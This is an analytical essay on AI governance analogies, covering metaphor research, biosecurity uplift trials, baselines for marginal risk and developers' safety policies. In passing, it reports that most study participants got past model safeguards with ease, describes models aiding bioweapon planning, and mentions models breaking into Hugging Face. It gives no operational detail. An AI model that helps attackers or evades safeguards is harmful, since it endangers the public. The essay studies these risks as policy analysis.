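Some arguments probably also stall because one side misunderstands the purpose of the comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many authors used the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, or to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These uses don't need a close likeness, though critics often object that the two technologies are too different. For example, one person mentions the nuclear treaties to suggest an option, and the other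 hears a claim that chips are like bombs and refutes that.

Maas cites a well-known experiment on crime as evidence that metaphors affect opinions. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was "a virus infecting" the city, with identical statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 3% named the metaphor as what had influenced them. In a second experiment, changing a single word produced nearly the same gap. Merely thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading had no effect, so the word seems to have worked by changing how people understood the report. In later experiments, described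 in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) looked for the same effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 Americans, and added a neutral version ("crime is a problem"). The metaphor made no difference in any of them. In the two experiments that recorded opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read.

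Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the problem was one item on the list, neighbourhood watch schemes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but a new survey of 242 people showed that the public now saw them as closer to reform. When the schemes were counted as reform, readers of the beast version chose enforcement about five percentage points more often, both in the largest of the earlier experiments and in a new one. Under the old count, the combined data showed the opposite effect.

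The researchers changed how they counted answers after a failed replication, which invites suspicion, but they also ran an experiment on 521 people without the disputed item. In that experiment, 54% chose the policy that matched their metaphor, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the metaphor had no effect. A German version with 115 participants was just as sensitive to how answers were counted. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the effect when they left out answers that mixed both kinds of policy, but not when they counted those answers as the original study had.

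So the effect on crime policy is probably real but small. The 2011 paper had reported that it was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the combined data of 2015, 51% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats chose enforcement, a gap about five times the size of the metaphor's effect. Research on other topics also finds a small average effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal wording and a change in attitude, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation. The correlation was highest, at 0.42, when a single fresh metaphor for a familiar subject came early in the message.

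The closest test for AI is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Some read, for example, that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The human-like wording made little or no difference to opinions on losing control of AI, safety testing or who is to blame for harms. A fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings of catastrophe, and their views did shift. One warning compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the comparison from that of the alarming claims around it.

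Changing the content of a message seems to do more than changing its wording. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans and found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children affected them most and the risk of extinction least. None of these studies tested the textbook comparison against the gun comparison. They suggest that hearing either one once would sway few people, but they don't show what happens after years of repetition or when a court turns a comparison into a legal category.

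### Who gains from which comparison

When an argument stalls, people start asking why the other side favors its comparison, and in the dispute over open weights it is easy to find financial motives. Nvidia gains if people accept that AI resembles free software and loses if they accept that chips resemble uranium. A developer of open-weight models such as Moonshot gains from comparisons with textbooks and encryption, because both circulate freely. A company that sells access to closed models gains from comparisons with weapons, because a rule against publishing dangerous weights would remove competitors that charge less.

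The companies' behaviour only partly fits this. Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter against their apparent interest. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic has asked for a regulator to screen advanced models before release, which would bind its own products. Anthropic has already experienced a restriction, as US export controls took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer. These actions don't prove that the companies are disinterested, because a company has several interests at once, including its standing with developers and officials, and a large firm may welcome rules that a small one can't afford to follow.

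Interests may also influence people who are sincere. Yuen Foong Khong's book *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how US officials decided in 1965 to send large forces to Vietnam. Many compared the situation to Korea, where American intervention had saved the South. George Ball, who opposed the escalation, compared it to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argues that officials used such analogies to work out what was at stake and what would succeed, as well as to justify decisions they had already made. If Khong is right, a chip seller may really see AI as software, and exposing the seller's motive won't change his mind.

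A motive affects how much weight to give someone's word. If Nvidia would call the uranium comparison lousy whether or not it was, we learn nothing from its chief executive saying so. But Huang also gave a reason, that China can make chips itself, and Nvidia's earnings don't affect whether that is true. The same goes for Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies copy its models through distillation. Axios reports that critics call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement may make the complaint hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether the copying took place or did any harm.

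### Making a comparison answerable

Several of the writers above suggest ways to argue better. Maas suggests that people ask which other metaphors they could have chosen and which features their own metaphor hides. One of Barnett's commenters proposed pairing every analogy with a competing one and explaining where AI falls between the two. These are good habits, but outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has followed them honestly.

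It is easier to check whether someone has said in advance what would defeat their own comparison. This applies the last part of the four-step test, the search for defeating differences, in public and before the evidence is available. Huang could say how large a shortfall in China's production of advanced chips, and in which year, would convince him that chips are scarce in the way uranium is. Patel could say how many chips Chinese factories would have to produce before he dropped the comparison. Someone who likens a model to a textbook could say how much better the model's users would have to do at a difficult laboratory task than readers with books and a search engine before she gave up the comparison.

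Another check is to draw an untested prediction from one's own comparison. Barak prefers to compare the training of AI models with human learning. Children learn best when easy lessons come before hard ones, so by this comparison, ordering the training material the same way should help models a great deal. Barak keeps the comparison but tells readers that he has yet to see a convincing demonstration of this.

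People can cheat at this too, by naming a defeating condition they are sure will never occur. Letting the opponent choose among several conditions helps, since she will pick one she thinks may well come true. The method can't help with someone who says that people have a right to publish models whatever the consequences, because no finding would change that view. But it would at least reveal this before the two sides spend time comparing AI to guns.

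## Is an AI model like a textbook? How much help it adds

On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. The following week, police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already publicly available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

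This was the textbook comparison, which holds that the soldier could have got from a library whatever he got from ChatGPT. That may well be true of each fact, but it leaves open whether he got further or faster with ChatGPT than he would have with a search engine, which can't be determined from a single case. Researchers have since run several experiments comparing people with and without a model, most of them on biology.

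### The argument at its strongest

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the core argument that although an open model can accurately describe the pathogens that cause pandemics, anyone can find the same information on the internet. The paper adds that a lack of information may not be what stops would-be attackers. Someone who has read how to grow a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practice, much as owning a surgery textbook isn't enough to perform surgery.

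*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists a wide range of benefits from open-weight models. Organisations can run them where sensitive data must stay on the premises or where the internet is unreliable. People can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and researchers with little money can build on them.

The deciding property is low marginal uplift, meaning that a model adds little to what an attacker could already do. Public availability and the need for practice are both reasons to expect low uplift. The wide benefits justify free circulation only if they outweigh the added harm, and that is easy to argue only when uplift is low.

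The argument also undercuts claims about a model's benefits, because if an attacker could easily find the same information elsewhere, so could a student of the same subject. A supporter can reasonably reply that most of the benefits lie in other subjects, or that models mainly save time, and that an hour saved matters more when millions of students save it than when a few attackers do. But someone who praises a model as a brilliant biology tutor can't also call it harmless on the grounds that people could learn just as much biology from a book.

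### Difference and ratio

Suppose a share p₀ of people succeed at some harmful task without a model, and a share p₁ succeed with it. We can state the model's uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀. The two measures can give opposite impressions, as two invented tasks show.

| Task | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
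|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 9 |
| Fairly easy | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 points | 100 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the model makes people ten times as likely to succeed at the very hard task, although 99% of them still fail. The model adds eleven times as many successes on the fairly easy task as on the very hard one, even though the ratio for the easier task looks trivial.

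Which task should worry us more depends on how many people try it and how much harm each success causes. If N people try and each success causes harm H, the model adds N × (p₁ − p₀) × H in harm. Nine extra successes that each started an epidemic would do far more harm than a hundred extra bicycle thefts.

The ratio is more useful to someone who has already estimated the present risk. That risk is N × p₀ × H, so multiplying it by the ratio gives the new risk without a separate estimate of p₀. Both calculations assume that N stays the same, but a model that makes a task look feasible may increase N by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried.

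The ratio also applies only to the part of the risk that the model affects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory study that found a fivefold uplift for novices, and associated that finding with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The total risk would double if, for instance, such novices accounted for a quarter of it and the risk from them rose fivefold while the rest stayed the same.

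Ratios are least reliable when the starting figure is close to zero, especially in small trials. Suppose one person in a group of 20 succeeds without a model and three in another group of 20 succeed with one. The ratio is 3, but one more success in the first group would have halved it. Real trials are often small, including one described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether Beam, the company's new model, was more help than Kimi K3 to novices planning, on paper, how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant.

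A high starting figure limits how large the ratio can be, as it did in a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic described in the model's system card (the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a difference of 38 percentage points and a ratio of 2.53 (Anthropic's figure, from the unrounded scores).

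Anthropic had decided that a ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 80 points, would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would be acceptable. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the other group would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points, below both thresholds for significant risk. The actual ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out serious risk and released the model with stricter safeguards.

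This trial graded participants' plans, so a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of building a weapon. Every plan contained critical failures. Such trials were also rare at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and credited only Anthropic with one.

### Six steps for assessing the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for assessing the misuse risk of open models, which they adapted from computer security.

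1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

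"It's already on the internet" answers step 2, but people often mistake it for an answer to step 4. The paper's example of fake sexual images shows the difference. People were making such images with Photoshop long before AI could, so the harm already existed. But users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone has done this, people with no photo-editing skill can easily produce the images. By early 2024 there were many known victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and saw no easy defence. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time.

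They then checked seven studies of the dangers of open models, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Some left out how bad the threat already was, and others left out existing defences. Those six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had made things worse, though the paper points out that this doesn't mean they were wrong. The authors concluded that there was too little research to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

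Supporters of the textbook comparison still cite two experiments on biology, one by RAND, a research institute, and one by OpenAI. Neither found that language models significantly improved access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. These results are now out of date, because the models were from 2023 and tests of more recent ones have had different results.

The six steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

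### What a textbook cannot do

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A good enough model could identify which source to trust, then answer questions and point out mistakes during the work.

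A model can also suggest methods that aren't in any book. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that, in tests by OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed improvements to real laboratory procedures. Models can also act, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, but in biology people or laboratory robots still have to handle the liquids and cells.

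None of this proves that the uplift is high. A patient tutor who is often wrong could leave students worse off than a good book would. Experiments are needed to show whether these abilities raise success rates, and so far the results depend heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

### Tests on a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well test-takers can troubleshoot virology experiments. In its hardest format, they must pick all the true statements, and no others, from several listed with each question. Expert virologists averaged about 22%. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57%, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card.

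These figures describe the model, not the person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one condition. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

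On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28% and those without scored 5%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41% and 10%. On both tests, the novices with models also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices look somewhat better by comparison. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 33% and the novices with models scored 25%.

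In the paper, novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% when they used models. This is a large effect, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.5. The paper's headline claim is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim in those words. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) instead of the success rates.

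Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, about twice the assisted novices' score. So the novices were getting only part of the available help, and could get more from the same models by using them better. Safeguards did little to limit that help, since about 90% of the participants who had models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

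Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long exercise on designing a virology experiment, in which the group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone in this exercise the published paper that explains the method. They suspect that models helped less because participants had to read the right source rather than search for it. If so, much of a model's advantage in such work comes from finding the right source, and a library with an excellent librarian might match it. This exercise is weak evidence, though, because model refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected it.

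Trials with written plans and protocols support the same conclusion as the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that access to models made non-experts almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, average scores on a virology protocol ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the group with the most capable version of the assistant, according to *Section 2*. Those who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The plans were therefore improving but still contained errors that could cause a project to fail.

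### A trial in the laboratory

The best evidence for the textbook comparison is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked.

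Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They used a harmless virus for five tasks that together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions. They received a goal, a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and unlimited attempts. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

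The models did not raise the share of people who completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

But so few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial would have found a statistically significant effect only 36% of the time, even if models had truly doubled the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 69% managed to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of people with models than without them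 reached the stage.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less trustworthy than the main measure, but it addresses the more useful question of how much models help with a typical task. The models could have slightly lowered novices' chances of success, made no difference or doubled them, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely with these models.

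The participants' own opinions are consistent with a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access grew more convinced that models would have helped.

Earlier laboratory trials were too small to support firm conclusions. In 2024, Anthropic tested eight people on basic tasks and saw no benefit from Claude. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published human studies, also lists a 2025 trial with five people in each group, whose results tended to favour the group with AI.

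### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Many people attribute the gap between the two kinds of test to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words and mostly learned through practice. On this view, a model can perfect a novice's plan, but the novice will still contaminate the samples. This is a modern version of the reply that textbook readers have to do the work themselves.

An invented example shows how such a bottleneck affects uplift. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, so she completes the project 3% of the time. A model that raises her chance at every step to 60% raises her overall chance to 8%, about 2.5 times as high, because the small gains multiply. Now suppose she has only a 1% chance at the last step and the model can't help with it. With the model's help on the other four steps, her overall chance rises from 0.06% to 0.13%. That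 is still about twice as high, but the increase is only about 0.07 percentage points. So one person may report a large uplift from a planning trial while another says the danger has barely changed, and both may be right.

Not everyone agrees that such a step exists. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests AI models, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different skills. Handling small volumes of liquid or keeping equipment sterile takes days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. The paper argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which American universities alone teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year.

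The laboratory trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without models succeeded. All eight people in Anthropic's trial also did surprisingly well. These results weaken the claim that a lack of hands-on training will stop an attacker. But they don't show high uplift. If novices can learn the manual work from videos, they don't need a model for it, so a model would have to help with the judgement that Jia and colleagues agree is hard to acquire.

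More direct evidence comes from a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It looks at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which is purely a computer problem, and then join them, which takes laboratory work. Of the 60 people with models who got far enough to request materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

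According to the participants' notebooks, many had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the manual part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. But transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

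Why the novices failed affects how long the trial's result will hold. If they had failed because they lacked manual skill, better models would change little. To the extent that they failed because the models of 2025 gave bad advice, better models could help more. The trial is still the best evidence that novices gained little in the laboratory at the time, but it is weak evidence about models released a year or more later.

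### Which users gain most

Novices have the most room to improve, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. An expert in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill the gaps in her knowledge, and she already has the manual skills that are supposedly the bottleneck. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

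Developers' assessments have shifted in this direction. In May 2025, a biosecurity expert who tested Claude Opus 4 thought it unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

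Other developers' models raise similar concerns. OpenAI treats the versions of GPT-5.6 that it released in August 2026 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It gave the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model built for life scientists, after finding that it fell below the top level, "Critical". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concluded that the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although it lacked judgement and still needed a person to guide it. These findings are mostly judgements from tests and interviews, so they carry less weight than a randomised trial would. But they all indicate that skilled users now gain something they wouldn't get from a book.

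The users who cause concern also include trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published that September, in which Anthropic had blocked risky biology work by scientists using Claude. These cases are a reason not to rely only on trials with novices, though five cases can't show how much Claude helped the scientists or that any of them meant harm.

The textbook comparison therefore holds for some uses and fails for others.

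| Use of the model | By a novice | By a trained scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a well-known fact | Holds | Holds |
| Solving problems or planning on a computer | Fails: scores several times higher with models | Probably fails: testers report meaningful help |
| Carrying out laboratory work | Roughly held for models of mid-2025 | Uncertain: no large trial has tested it |

The entries in the top row explain why OpenAI's answer about Las Vegas was reasonable if the soldier only looked things up. If he used ChatGPT to check a plan or correct a mistake, it didn't matter that each fact was publicly available. The table covers biology, and the comparison fits computer security less well, where a model can carry out the work itself.

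The entry for novices in the laboratory is the most likely to change, because it is based on models that are now more than a year old and the reanalysis suggests that newer ones would give better advice. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models. A supporter of the textbook comparison could say now how much uplift in those trials would persuade her to abandon the comparison.

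## Added compared with what? The choice of baseline

Every uplift trial needs a control group and a rule about what that group may use. Active Site allowed the internet but no AI, while Reflection allowed Kimi K3. Both measured marginal uplift, but a model could add a great deal to a search engine and nothing to Kimi K3. "Marginal" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the baseline, which is the situation without the model. This criterion was supposed to end the dispute over reference classes, but choosing a baseline also means choosing a comparison, so the dispute continues over the baseline.

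### One model against five baselines

Suppose 6% of people who attempt a harmful task with a new model succeed. How much the model adds depends on what they would have used instead.

| What people would otherwise use | Succeed with it | Added by the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from before AI chatbots | 2% | 4 points | 3 |
| Today's web, with AI blocked | 3% | 3 points | 2 |
| The same developer's model from last year | 4% | 2 points | 1.5 |
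| The best open-weight model | 5% | 1 point | 1.2 |
| A rival's hosted model | 6% | 0 points | 1 |

An opponent of the release can quote the top row and a supporter the bottom one, and both will be telling the truth.

Companies tend to use something like the top row when they define which capabilities are dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a slightly later date. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace a scarce specialist whom a team would have needed with only the best AI of 2023. A fixed date is useful because it doesn't move as models improve. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, because nobody can take back the open-weight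 models published since then, so it overstates what withholding one more model would achieve.

Experimenters mostly compare models with web search. That comparison tests the textbook argument directly, and it is easy to run as long as participants have no access to AI. It has the same weakness as the fixed-date baseline, since a real attacker has no reason to avoid AI.

Developers often compare a new model with an older one of their own to decide whether it needs a fresh assessment. Anthropic, for example, promises a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Under that rule, several small improvements can add up to a difference large enough to require a new analysis. They might never do so if the company compared each model only with the one released just before it.

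The best open-weight model is the natural baseline for a company about to publish weights. Tse and colleagues reason that an open model adds minimal risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. This argument is strong when its premise is true. But they also point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A small model with the same abilities would still help attackers who couldn't run the large one.

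Rivals' hosted models matter most to companies competing at the frontier. Because a hosted model has safeguards, a downloadable model of equal ability would normally add more for an attacker than the zero shown in the bottom row. How much more depends on how well the rival's safeguards work. Few of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues showed any difficulty getting past such safeguards. If attackers find it equally easy, the downloadable model adds close to zero.

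Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses two baselines. The dangers it tracks include only outcomes that nobody could bring about without general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study as one whose control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. As existing models improve, such a study will tend to find less uplift from each new model, even while the danger compared with a world without AI keeps growing.

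### Ten small steps

Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1%, and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of its current value. After n releases the chance is 1% × 1.1ⁿ.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 3rd | 1.21% | 1.33% | 0.12 points | 0.33 points |
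| 5th | 1.46% | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10th | 2.36% | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |

A regulator that blocks only releases adding 0.25 points or more would let all ten through. The attacker's chance would end up 2.6 times as high, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. The rule would block an eleventh release, which would add 0.26 points, but most of the damage would already be done. If the regulator measured every release against the original 1%, it would block the third.

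Lowering the limit doesn't fix this, because developers can release smaller improvements more often. Switching to ratios doesn't fix it either, since every step in the example has the same modest ratio of 1.1.

Small steps are also nearly impossible to measure. A trial would need about 160,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% at the usual significance level. Detecting the whole rise from 1% to 2.6% would take about 1,100 per group, still many times the size of Active Site's trial. If a rule compares each model with its predecessor, the usual finding will therefore be "no significant uplift", whether or not the risk is growing.

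Tse and colleagues likewise warn that releases of open-weight models can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review whether this trend has changed what is safe to release.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

The baseline can also include things that haven't happened yet. A developer may argue that its release adds nothing because a competitor will soon publish something similar. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) consider how this argument applies to publishing AI research. They accept that a publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other. But they think researchers should not count the chance that another research group will publish it, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled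 out across the whole field?"

Their example is GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile, because a malicious person could easily do the same. Their publication itself helped to make OpenAI's decision futile, since other people could now use the rebuilt model.

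Suppose ten developers can all build the same dangerous model, and the harm is the same whether one of them publishes it or all ten do. If each expects another to publish, each correctly concludes that its own release adds no harm, and all ten publish. If each expects the others to hold back, each correctly concludes that its own release would cause all the harm, and nobody publishes. Marginal reasoning is consistent with both outcomes and gives no reason to prefer either, but asking what the whole field should do does give a reason.

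The obvious reply is that no developer decides for the whole field. If each of the other nine independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do so is only 39%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls to 0.2%, and a developer that holds back will almost certainly have given up the benefits of release for nothing. Anthropic adds that if a cautious developer stops while others continue, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research.

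This reply is strong, but it doesn't justify dismissing restraint altogether, for three reasons. First, holding back can buy time even when it can't prevent a release, and defenders may be able to use a delay of several months. Second, developers watch one another when they make these decisions, and Anthropic lists setting an example among the ways it hopes to improve the industry's practices. Third, a similar release elsewhere may not reach the same attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that states may be able to do the research themselves. Many other wrongdoers can't, so it is a mistake to set the baseline by the most capable attacker.

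Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to what is already in print, which seems too strict. Norms or laws could still change whether a competitor publishes next year, but no norm can remove a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe are more convincing when they recommend judging the family of models and methods that a paper is likely to lead to. Critics of OpenAI's caution had objected that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, and within months other researchers had begun to solve that problem.

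### What companies have promised about their rivals

The argument about rivals has made its way into company policy. OpenAI says that if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and then meet three conditions:

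- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. The conditions prevent a company from quietly copying a rival. But a company can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, and if every company adopted the clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but it has the same weakness as the ten small steps, because a company could judge each adjustment too small to be meaningful. The clause may also change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite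 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has moved further from its original position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It adds that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, has not yet arisen.

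This lets Anthropic go ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When it relies on this argument, Anthropic must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This is valuable because a marginal comparison alone wouldn't show outsiders the absolute risk.

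The policy can also make Anthropic stricter. If the company has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

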